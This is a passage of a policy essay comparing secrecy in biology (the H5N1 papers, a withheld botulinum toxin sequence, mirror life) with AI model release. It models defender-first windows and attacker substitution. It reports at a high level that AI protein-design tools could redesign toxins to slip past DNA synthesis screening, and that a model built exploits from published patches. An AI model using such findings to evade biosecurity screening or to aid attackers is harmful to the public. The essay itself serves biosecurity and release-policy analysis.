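Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* noted that export controls might still affect publication after the board's reversal. The Dutch government held that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology and required a licence under European Union rules. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic research, but he applied, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. Erasmus Medical Center then challenged the requirement. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court set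 that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June.

### How long did the details stay secret?

Kawaoka's paper appeared 153 days after 1 December 2011, and Fouchier's appeared 204 days after that date. The dispute caused only part of this delay, because the journals had not yet published either paper when the board gave its advice. If they would otherwise have published both at the end of January 2012, which is only a guess, the dispute delayed Kawaoka's paper by three months and Fouchier's by nearly five.

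Fouchier waited another twelve weeks after the board reversed its advice. The licence can account for at most four of those weeks. *Science* also needed time for the corrections and further review that the board had requested.

Some information may have stayed secret for longer. According to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012), Fouchier had told the board some things that it did not want him to add to the paper.

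### Why did the board change its mind?

Between the two votes, the authors revised their manuscripts and presented more data. The board also received a classified security briefing and unpublished information about how H5N1 was changing in nature. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the board's members drew opposite conclusions from this evidence.

They disagreed first about what Fouchier's paper would let someone do. The majority thought neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, so neither would help anyone cause harm in the near term. The majority would have wanted to reconsider if either paper had described such a virus. The minority thought Fouchier's paper did describe one and was "immediately and directly enabling". They were less worried about Kawaoka's because his team had used less dangerous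 strains.

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected that health officials could look for similar genetic changes in wild viruses, better judge which strains were dangerous, and choose strains for vaccines. The minority replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, and that watching for the laboratory changes could distract officials from more important ones. They also doubted that existing surveillance could detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread.

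Scientists outside the board had made a broader case for openness. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said that knowledge of the altered virus could speed up the development of treatments. The virologist Vincent Racaniello argued for publishing in full because he thought that little-known scientists with a fresh view often do the best experiments, and that a restricted list of readers would probably leave them out (Zimmer, 2011, *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*).

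The majority also worried about international cooperation. WHO's member countries had agreed in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, to share flu viruses and the benefits of studying them. Fouchier and Kawaoka had obtained their samples through WHO's network. If the United States appeared to be hiding useful results, other countries might become less willing to cooperate.

It is hard to tell which of these arguments changed the most votes. Kawaoka believed the board had come to understand the public-health implications better. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained to NIH afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. Outsiders couldn't check how much the secret briefing had mattered.

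### Why redaction failed

The board's original plan relied on a system that did not exist. When NIH announced the board's advice in December, it said the government was working on a secure way to give the full details to people who needed them. Participants at the Geneva meeting considered how to decide who qualified, send the information safely to public-health laboratories in many countries, and prevent leaks. They concluded that nobody could set this up quickly enough. In March, the board no longer recommended redaction but still called for such a system.

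The system would have had to either exclude some laboratories that could use the results or include so many recipients that a leak was likely. Meta's LLaMA later leaked after Meta shared it with many researchers.

Export law also complicated sharing the missing details with a few foreign laboratories. It generally exempts information that anyone can read but may cover details that a researcher sends privately to colleagues abroad, so publishing the papers in full would have been legally simpler in some respects.

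The details were also no longer very secret. Fouchier had discussed the work at a conference, and the journals, the board and the Geneva participants had all seen the manuscripts. Some Geneva participants thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing details, since neither team had used new methods.

Even a perfectly redacted paper would have revealed that the experiment had worked. That knowledge was useful to a well-equipped laboratory because it removed the main doubt about whether to try, as the announcement of GPT-3 may have done for OpenAI's rivals. The board knowingly accepted this risk because it wanted governments to prepare for a natural pandemic.

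### Did the delay slow other groups?

Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams reached similar results at about the same time, so neither had a long lead. Other teams were close to the same results. The board's members wrote in January 2012 that "several" teams had had some success making H5N1 spread efficiently between mammals.

In May 2013 a team led by Chen Hualan at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China published comparable work in *Science*, on hybrid bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between guinea pigs. This was a year after Kawaoka's paper and just over ten months after Fouchier's. If those papers had been published earlier, Chen's team could have had the details at most a few months sooner. We can't tell from these dates whether that would have helped the team, which was studying different viruses.

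The research pause probably slowed the field more than the redaction did. The researchers planned to stop for 60 days but did not end the pause until January 2013. Even then, work remained on hold in countries that had not yet settled their safety rules, including the United States. For about a year, many of the laboratories best able to extend the work had agreed not to. The pause bound only those who joined it, and it also hindered defenders because it stopped all experiments on the altered viruses, presumably including tests of vaccines against them.

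Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause harm. This fits the majority's view that the papers were not immediately dangerous but doesn't prove it, because few people may have both the skill and the desire to misuse them.

### From withholding papers to stopping research

The board concluded from the dispute that funders should look for such risks before an experiment begins, not when the paper is ready. The US government released its first policy of this kind on 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second meeting. Under this policy, federal agencies would regularly review the research they funded on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

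In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government went further and paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The pause applied to work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or contagious. NIH lifted it in December 2017 and added a further review before it would fund such projects (The Verge, *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding*, 2017). By early 2019 the government had approved new bird flu projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier under these rules.

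The COVID-19 pandemic renewed pressure for tighter rules, because some people suspected the virus had come from a laboratory. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* announced that the agency was no longer taking applications for such work and intended to suspend existing funding. The order also called for a new policy by 2 September. The administration missed that deadline, as the Daily Caller News Foundation reported that autumn.

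The United States Government (2026) adopted the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It replaces the rules of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or changing which hosts it infects. A new independent body must review any research that might meet this definition before it can get federal money. The government would probably refuse to fund the 2011 experiments today, since both teams sought two of the listed outcomes.

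The policy puts much less emphasis on publication. Editors "could consider" a stricter review of sensitive manuscripts, and authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. Funders can also require researchers to warn a journal before submitting a paper. The main change is that the danger of the information itself can now count against a project before it starts, because the definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning harm that could follow from the spread of knowledge.

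| Measure | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and journals hold back details of the two papers | December 2011 to May and June 2012 | 5–7 months |
| Researchers pause their work voluntarily | January 2012 to January 2013 | 12 months |
| US government pauses some new funding | October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months |
| NIH suspends projects under the 2025 order | from mid-2025 | over a year |

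Stopping research can prevent accidents as well as misuse, while withholding a paper can at most prevent misuse. But the government can directly control only the research it pays for. Private laboratories could continue without federal money, though the government is considering further rules for them. The ban also exempts purely computational work, even when researchers use software to design new pathogens, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns.

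Critics think the policy is too broad and too vague. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned it would hinder the response to future outbreaks. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease.

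The suspension has reached well beyond bird flu. Huxiu reported in September 2026 that 40 projects halted in 2025 would stay on hold. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that these projects could move forward only once the government had set up the review body and issued detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026.

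## What do other withheld biology results show, and how far does the comparison hold?

The H5N1 papers came out in full within seven months, so they can't show what happens when biologists keep a detail secret for longer. Biologists have rarely tried that, but in 2013 a team in California withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin. CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details* reports that two people involved in the publication knew of no earlier case in which life scientists had voluntarily withheld findings for security reasons. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, suspected that it had happened fairly often without anyone hearing about it. In most of the disputes that did become public, the journal published the work despite objections.

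### A toxin that turned out to be less dangerous

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles antitoxins against it in case of an attack. Scientists had known of seven types since 1970. On 7 October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported finding an eighth in a sample from a sick baby. None of the available antitoxins worked against it in their tests on mice, so they left the toxin's genetic sequence out of their papers and planned to publish it once someone had developed an antitoxin.

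Some scientists thought it was too soon to publish anything. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the H5N1 teams, asked "Why rush now?", as Branswell reported in Scientific American. One of the journal's reviewers had suggested waiting a year or two and then publishing everything, but the editors felt obliged to tell other scientists about the discovery promptly.

The journal also implied that the government had approved the arrangement. In *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014), a US health official replied that the government had not seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them, and had not recommended withholding the sequence.

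Federal officials mainly wanted the bacterium itself, so they could test the stockpiled antitoxin against it. According to NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin?* (2014), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked Arnon for it in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. Arnon turned down other specialists too. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients, and wondered whether the toxin was just a hybrid of known types.

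The toxin was a hybrid. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported that within a year of receiving the bacterium, CDC scientists had found that the stockpiled antitoxin neutralized the toxin. Susan Maslanka, head of the CDC's botulism laboratory team, guessed that the California scientists had used an older and weaker antitoxin. Food and Drug Administration scientists, who knew of the CDC's early results, published the sequence in December 2014.

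The sequence therefore stayed secret for 14 months after the first papers. Withholding caused all of that delay, as it does when a developer withholds finished model weights. But the refusal to share the bacterium did more harm. If the CDC had received it in 2011, its scientists might well have shown that the antitoxin worked before Arnon's papers came out, in which case there would have been little reason to withhold anything.

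CIDRAP reports that Paul Keim, a former chair of the US biosecurity advisory board, praised the Californians for recognising the risk and the journal for leaving out the sequence. But he thought other laboratories should have received the bacterium sooner and the sequence in confidence. Instead, scientists had to work out the sequence a second time. He suggested that a neutral third party could hold such data, or that the authors could set a date for releasing it.

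### Papers that journals published despite objections

In 2005 Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University modelled what would happen if a terrorist put botulinum toxin in the US milk supply. The US health department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish their paper, arguing that it would help terrorists. The journal held it for four weeks and published it on 28 June (McCook, *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all*). It made no substantive changes (Check 2005, *Bioterror paper gets online*).

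Bruce Alberts, then president of the academy, replied that much of the information was already on the internet and that publishing such analyses could make the country safer. Wein hoped that publicity would pressure a government and a food industry that had done little about the danger. Four weeks was long enough for the journal to hear the officials' objections but far too short for dairies to change how they protected milk.

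Four other well-known papers came out with nothing important removed. In 2001 Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally created an unusually deadly mousepox virus. Critics feared that someone might use the same approach on smallpox. A Saint Louis University team researching defences had made a similar virus by 2003.

In 2002 Eckard Wimmer's team at Stony Brook, New York, announced that it had built poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail. Some members of Congress proposed a resolution criticising *Science* for publishing the paper. The genetic sequence the team used had been public for about two decades, so the main news was that the method worked.

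In October 2005, *Science* and *Nature* published the rest of the 1918 flu virus's genetic sequence and an account of how a US team had reconstructed the virus. The federal biosecurity board had reviewed the work shortly beforehand and supported publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times*. Researchers working in a Canadian high-security laboratory reported their own tests of a reconstructed virus 15 months later, in January 2007. They were experts and had every published detail, though they spent part of that time on animal experiments and getting the paper published.

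David Evans's team at the University of Alberta told a World Health Organization committee in November 2016 that it had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018. Biosecurity specialists objected that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, which no longer exists outside two official laboratories. Journalists had already been reporting the result for about six months before publication, so if *PLOS ONE* had also rejected the paper, only the details would have stayed secret.

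As with the H5N1 papers, nobody is known to have used any of these in an attack.

### Sharing sensitive data by tier

After the toxin papers, Relman complained that biologists could only publish their work to everyone or have the government classify it. A 2025 paper in *Science* used a third option.

Companies that make DNA to order check orders against records of dangerous sequences. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and colleagues began a study that found AI tools could redesign proteins of concern, including toxins, so that the screening software failed to recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that the team followed the computer-security custom of delayed disclosure and worked privately with DNA companies and others for ten months to improve the software. The team published its findings on 2 October 2025, after companies had widely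 adopted the improvements.

The team still withheld some data and code, which the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds in tiers based on how dangerous they could be. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. IBBIS can release material once the risk has passed, and it has an endowment to keep the system running.

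This is close to what Keim had proposed, and it provides the kind of sharing system missing in the H5N1 dispute. But Microsoft's account gives no figures for how many people have applied or how many the committee has refused. It also doesn't show that outsiders couldn't find the same weakness with their own protein-design software. James Diggans, who worked on the project, told a National Academies workshop that the field needed more formal norms for deciding which information is too hazardous to share.

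Laboratory work made the weakness look less urgent. In a follow-up study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested redesigned versions of harmless proteins. They concluded that the AI tools of the time could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it escaped screening and still worked. Tools have improved since, so the result may not hold for long.

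Other proposals would extend tiered access to the data that AI models learn from, which would change US policy. In 2004 a National Research Council committee advised against any restriction on the genetic data of microbes, even those that terrorists might use, as Russo reported in *NRC wants genome data unfettered*. Federal rules still follow this approach, controlling who may possess the most dangerous microbes but not who may read their sequences, according to EBRC (2026), an engineering biology consortium.

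*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), an article in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data and leaving nearly everything else open. Its proponents worry that others can easily undo a developer's precautions. The developers of Evo 2, a biology model with downloadable weights, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it further on such viruses, and its predictions about them improved. Restricting data can't fully prevent this, because nobody can recall sequences already made public.

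Another option is to restrict the AI tools themselves. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) suggest how developers might do this. According to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), their framework would make access depend on how risky each tool is. OpenAI already does something similar. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, it invites organisations to describe themselves and their planned work, and vetted ones can then use its models for legitimate biology.

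### Agreeing not to make mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of each. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to make such bacteria, rather than to withhold papers about them.

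Nobody has made mirror life. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to make it in 10 to 30 years. Some of the people behind the warning had once worked towards it. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they believed that nobody was still actively trying to make it.

Their call has led to many meetings and statements. The National Academies held a workshop on the science and on possible rules. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four leaders include the heads of the European Research Council and a Chinese research institute, is preparing policy recommendations. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly declared that mirror organisms "should never be created". The British government promised to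 work on the risks. None of these steps is a binding ban. Nield's *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026) described a possible way to detect mirror organisms, which would help if someone ignored the call.

Researchers still disagree about where mirror-biology research should stop. Mirror-image molecules cannot reproduce, and some might make useful medicines. A brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers, published by the United Nations University (UNU), rates the risks of the molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. But better techniques for making the molecules could also bring researchers closer to making a mirror organism. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* about whether restrictions should cover work on the molecules too. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports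 that although scientists widely agree mirror life would be dangerous, preventing it is proving harder than one might expect.

Some immunologists doubt that the danger is as great as the warning suggested. One of them, Perrin, told the American Association of Immunologists that the report paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the many drugs available (AAI, 2025). Ruslan Medzhitov, a co-author of the report, replied that everyone needed to agree on how to proceed because an escape could be devastating.

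The call has required researchers to give up little so far, since nobody was close to succeeding. Its public explanation of the danger also gave any malicious reader a goal. That risk was reasonable because such a reader would need a decade or more of difficult research to achieve it.

| Case | What people held back | For how long | Who else produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mousepox, 2001 | nothing important | – | a US team by 2003 |
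| Poliovirus, 2002 | nothing important | – | not clear |
| Milk supply, 2005 | the whole paper | 4 weeks | not known |
| 1918 flu, 2005 | nothing important | – | a team working in Canada, 15 months later |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | the genetic sequence | 14 months | US government scientists, once they had the bacterium |
| Horsepox, 2018 | the details, while journals decided | 14 months after the first presentation | no independent repeat known |
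| AI-designed proteins, 2025 | the finding, then some data and code | about 2 years, and some data still restricted | not known |
| Mirror life, 2024 | the experiment itself | ongoing | nobody |

### Which differences make secrecy work better in biology?

Biology has fewer groups able to reach a given result than AI does, which makes secrets last longer. In Commey's simple model of competing routes, if each capable group has a 1 in 60 chance of success each month, the average wait for the first success is 30 months with two groups and six months with ten. A small field can also agree to stop, as the H5N1 researchers did for a year. Dozens of AI companies in competing countries would find such an agreement much harder to reach.

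Weaker commercial pressure also helps withholding work in biology. There is no large market for a deadlier virus, so few laboratories will hurry to match one, whereas a model that finds software flaws has paying customers. Some risky biology does have commercial value, though. A drug company helped pay for the horsepox work because it wanted a vaccine, and the hope of new medicines makes mirror molecules hard to restrict.

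Biologists have more reason than AI companies to break a voluntary agreement to stay silent, even if fewer rivals are likely to match what they hide. A biologist who withholds a result gives up much of the credit for it, and other scientists can't check the work. An AI company, however, can sell access to a model while keeping the method secret.

Biologists learn many skills by practice, such as keeping cells healthy or working out why an experiment failed, and a paper can't fully convey them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists when it tried to make weapons from botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s, but it is not known to have hurt anyone with either. Rummel similarly doubted that the genetic sequence of the Californian toxin alone would let anyone make a dangerous weapon.

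But this barrier slows people down whether or not the paper is public. Specialists who followed the 1918 flu work took 15 months to report their own results, although nothing had been withheld. A long lag in biology is therefore weak evidence that secrecy works, as it was with GPT-3. The need for skill also doesn't stop insiders, who already have it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

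The barrier may also be falling. An AI model can answer a beginner's questions at any hour, which used to require an experienced colleague. OpenAI vets organisations partly because its models could help someone do harm. A model can't do the physical work by itself, but a beginner with good advice may waste fewer attempts. If so, the details a paper leaves out will matter less over time, because a model could help the reader fill them in.

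Governments have stronger controls in biology, although most apply to materials instead of information. They can license laboratories that hold dangerous microbes and require DNA companies to check orders. In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues call DNA synthesis a "key choke point" because it turns a digital design into physical material. Screening DNA orders was still voluntary in the United States in mid-2026, when the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make it compulsory. These controls protect people even after a paper is public, so they reduce the need for secrecy but do little to make it more effective.

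Advanced chips are a partial equivalent in AI, since governments can track and restrict them. A government can also force a company to take a hosted model offline, as happened with Fable 5. Neither measure has much effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

The largest difference is what happens after a secret gets out. Someone who reads a leaked virology paper still has to do months of laboratory work and buy materials from suppliers who may ask questions. Leaked model weights, such as those of Meta's LLaMA, work immediately and as well as the original. A published training method is more like the virology paper, because the reader must still obtain the chips and train the model. Published weights are more like the live bacterium, except that anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost.

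Leaks therefore do more damage in AI, but successful withholding also stops more people, because it shuts out everyone who can't train a comparable model. Leaving details out of a biology paper stops fewer people, because most of those who don't get the details couldn't have used them anyway.

### Should AI developers learn from biology?

Biologists have already made some mistakes that AI developers could avoid, and the lesson applies to model files as well as microbes. Arnon's department decided largely by itself that its discovery was too dangerous to share, and then kept the bacterium from the people best able to test that belief. An AI developer could do the same with a model it considers too capable to release. Anthropic avoided this by letting the UK's AI Security Institute test Mythos Preview.

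Biologists also learned that a system for sharing restricted information has to be in place before it is needed. Officials had none ready for H5N1, and more than a year later Relman was still asking for one. Horvitz's team had to design its own. Arturo Casadevall, a journal editor and member of the biosecurity board, told NPR in 2014 that journals were handling such papers case by case and lacked the expertise to do it well. AI companies that design a new access programme for each dangerous model are in a similar position.

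The strongest objection is that there are only a handful of cases, and they became famous because people argued about them. If scientists have quietly withheld results, as Relman suspected, nobody can count how often withholding them worked. Nor can anyone point to an attack that secrecy prevented or that a published paper caused.

Nothing terrible followed the publication of the mousepox and 1918 flu papers, but the need for laboratory skill may have prevented their misuse. Downloaded weights have no such protection, so those papers don't show that AI developers can safely publish weights. Few laboratories have repeated the horsepox work, but it attracted few competitors. OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks, so the horsepox case is not a good reason to expect an AI company to keep a capability to itself for years.

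## When does a delay help defenders more than attackers?

If a developer can withhold a capability for only a few months, the delay improves safety only if defenders use the time better than attackers do. That depends on who lacks the capability, how soon each group would find a substitute, and how quickly a defence can reach the people who need it.

### How true information can cause harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The danger can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or from a general idea, because people who learn that something is possible are more likely to try it and succeed. Even public information can become more dangerous when someone draws attention to it, because a warning about the worst threats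 helps an adversary choose among the many ways to do harm.

Leaving out the details, as the US biosecurity board first wanted for the H5N1 papers, deals only with dangerous data. It may also make the idea more attractive, since an adversary who notices the omission may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to do nothing, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its dangers. He also noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. But he thought future science might produce knowledge that could cause a catastrophe if people misused it.

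### Who gains more from publication?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, and then whether attackers could understand and apply it.

Both questions apply to defenders too, but defenders also need a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an effective fix exists, how many more people would work on it after publication, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

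The attackers who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use it but not to make the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea helps highly capable groups, working code helps less capable ones, and model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

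Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, at least once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write the patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so a long delay gains little.

People on both sides of the GPT-2 dispute compared the release to this practice. OpenAI called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build OpenGPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay of several months compared badly with the month or so common for software flaws.

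Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the comparison holds for most AI research, because attackers often use AI to exploit the way people live and work. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's useful habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but companies would have to monitor calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also test their fakes against a public detector to find the ones it misses.

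They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse, so publishing research that harms security could still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

Mythos Preview fits the software comparison much better than GPT-2 did, since defenders can patch the flaws it finds. But a model can go on to find other flaws after each patch. AI is also weakening the conditions that justified giving software makers a head start, typically 90 days. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a head start works if attackers don't already know the flaw, if the maker can patch it before someone else finds it, and if attackers need a long time to work out the flaw from the patch. AI tools help attackers find flaws independently,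 and have cut the time between a patch and a working attack from days or weeks to hours.

### The odds that protection comes first

In July 2026 Commey put part of this argument into a formula for a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before its general release. Under the formula, these defenders get a head start only if they deploy protection both before the release and before attackers obtain an adequate substitute.

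Suppose that attackers find a substitute at a rate of L per year, defenders deploy protection at a rate of M per year, and the window lasts T years. A rate of 4 per year means an average wait of three months. The chance that protection comes first is

M/(M + L) × (1 − e^(−(M + L)T)),

where e is about 2.718. The fraction M/(M + L) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The rest of the formula is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

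Take a six-month window (T = 0.5) and attackers who need five months on average (L = 2.4), which is within the range of lags that AISI measured for cyber capabilities. If defenders need three months on average (M = 4), the chance is

4/6.4 × (1 − e^(−3.2)) ≈ 0.60.

If they need a year (M = 1), it is

1/3.4 × (1 − e^(−1.7)) ≈ 0.24.

| Defenders' average time | Protection comes first | Attackers' substitute comes first | Neither before release |
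|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 12 months | 24% | 58% | 18% |

Extending the window to a year would raise the chance only from 60% to 62% for the faster defenders and from 24% to 28% for the slower ones. Even an endless window could not raise those chances above M/(M + L), which is about 63% and 29% respectively. Halving the faster defenders' average time to six weeks would help them more, raising their chance within the original six months to 76%.

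A window can also be too short. At the rates in the faster case, a two-week window like the one Z.ai gave its partners would succeed only 14% of the time.

Commey therefore recommends tying the general release to milestones rather than a fixed date, which indicates little about whether anyone is safer. These milestones include tested patches and support for organisations that could not otherwise install them.

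### Why restriction can favour attackers

Restriction also shuts out defenders who aren't on the developer's list, such as small hospitals and volunteers who maintain open-source software. Government agencies and rich criminal groups may find substitutes more easily than these defenders, since they can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries. Commey's central result is that restriction gives these sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than the excluded defenders do.

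Commey's illustrative rates for obtaining a substitute are 0.95 per year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for excluded defenders. At these rates, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. Releasing the model at the start would have given all of them access, a gain of 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If defenders obtained substitutes faster than attackers, release would add more access for attackers.

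This result doesn't by itself justify release, because it covers only who has access, not what they do with it. A capability may be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the capability is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders. Release then adds more to attackers' power than to defenders', even though attackers would have found substitutes sooner.

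It also leaves out opportunistic attackers, who have little skill or money and would not look for a substitute. Restriction may keep the capability from nearly all of them, while public release gives it to any of them who can run the model. A developer can't undo a public release if the damage is worse than expected.

The case for restriction is weakest against a state that already has an equivalent model, because restriction takes nothing from that state but still denies defenders a tool. Restriction would have to prevent enough harm by other people to make up for that loss to defenders.

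*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open-weight models may reduce visibility without proportionately reducing risk. This could happen if users switch to a less closely monitored substitute.

### Which policy does best?

Commey compared four policies by adding up their expected benefits and harms over time. "Safeguarded" open weights come with default protections. A skilled attacker can remove these protections, but they may still deter a casual one. They can also get in a defender's way.

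The comparison covered 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including how fast attackers find substitutes, how much opportunistic misuse there is, and how much defenders gain from having many people at work.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it did best |
|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights at once | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then safeguarded open weights | 31.3% |
| Controlled access only | 18.3% |
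| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and Commey warns that the inputs are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The results depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for those inputs. Controlled access did best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and in 32.3% when they were wide. The defender-first window only barely won in nearly a fifth of the combinations where it did best.

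The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access did best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2% when it was in the highest. That share fell from 25.3% when attackers' substitution was in its slowest quarter to 12.9% when it was in its fastest. The case for restriction is therefore stronger for someone who mainly fears many unskilled attackers than for someone who mainly fears a few skilled ones.

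### How far do the assumptions hold?

The constant rates in the window formula fit theft or a leak better than training a model, which takes months. If attackers instead obtained their substitute after exactly five months, defenders who need three months on average would finish first 81% of the time rather than 60%.

Defenders cannot finish on the first day either, since they have to find and fix flaws, then test the fixes, before installing them. If both sides took exactly their average time, defenders who need three months would always win and those who need a year would always lose. The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate, and the defenders' actual odds could be far better or worse.

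The rates may also depend on the size of the lead. Bostrom suggested that military secrets might leak faster as the technological gap grows, so a country could stay only about one generation ahead. If the same is true of AI, an unusually strong model may attract more attempts to steal or match it.

Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders progress independently, but defenders' work can speed attackers up because a published patch shows where the flaw was. GLM-5.3, for example, built attacks on Firefox from published fixes. A larger group of partners protects more systems but creates more chances for a leak, which Commey leaves out. A single open-weight release can also give attackers and excluded defenders a substitute for the withheld model on the same day. If both groups get access mainly this way, the attackers' advantage in access may be small.

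The same delay can be nearly useless against a foreign intelligence agency and valuable against ordinary criminals, a difference that averaging over attackers hides. Suppose defenders need three months on average and the delay gives them a six-month window. Protection would come first 25% of the time against a skilled group that finds a substitute in one month on average, and 80% of the time against a group that needs two years.

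Shevlane and Dafoe had made a similar point about GPT-2, warning against judging a publication only by what the most capable attackers could do. A state might well have been able to rebuild the model, but many other potential attackers had less talent and computing power.

The release date of a comparable open-weight model is also a poor measure of when attackers can use a capability. Many attackers could not get the specialised processors needed to run Kimi K3, for which Moonshot recommends at least 64, and an attacker who steals a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for a public release.

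After attackers obtain a model, they still have to choose targets, break in and avoid detection. Commey lists six important quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers need to get a substitute model and how long defenders need to turn a model into working protection. The five months in the worked cases is a lag between models, so a particular attacker may need more or less time.

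### A rival calculation

Landolt and colleagues modelled release as a game and reached a more favourable view of giving defenders access first. In the game, the developer chooses how long defenders have exclusive access, and then attackers and defenders race to exploit or patch the same flaws. Attackers need to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait about nine weeks for every user to install it.

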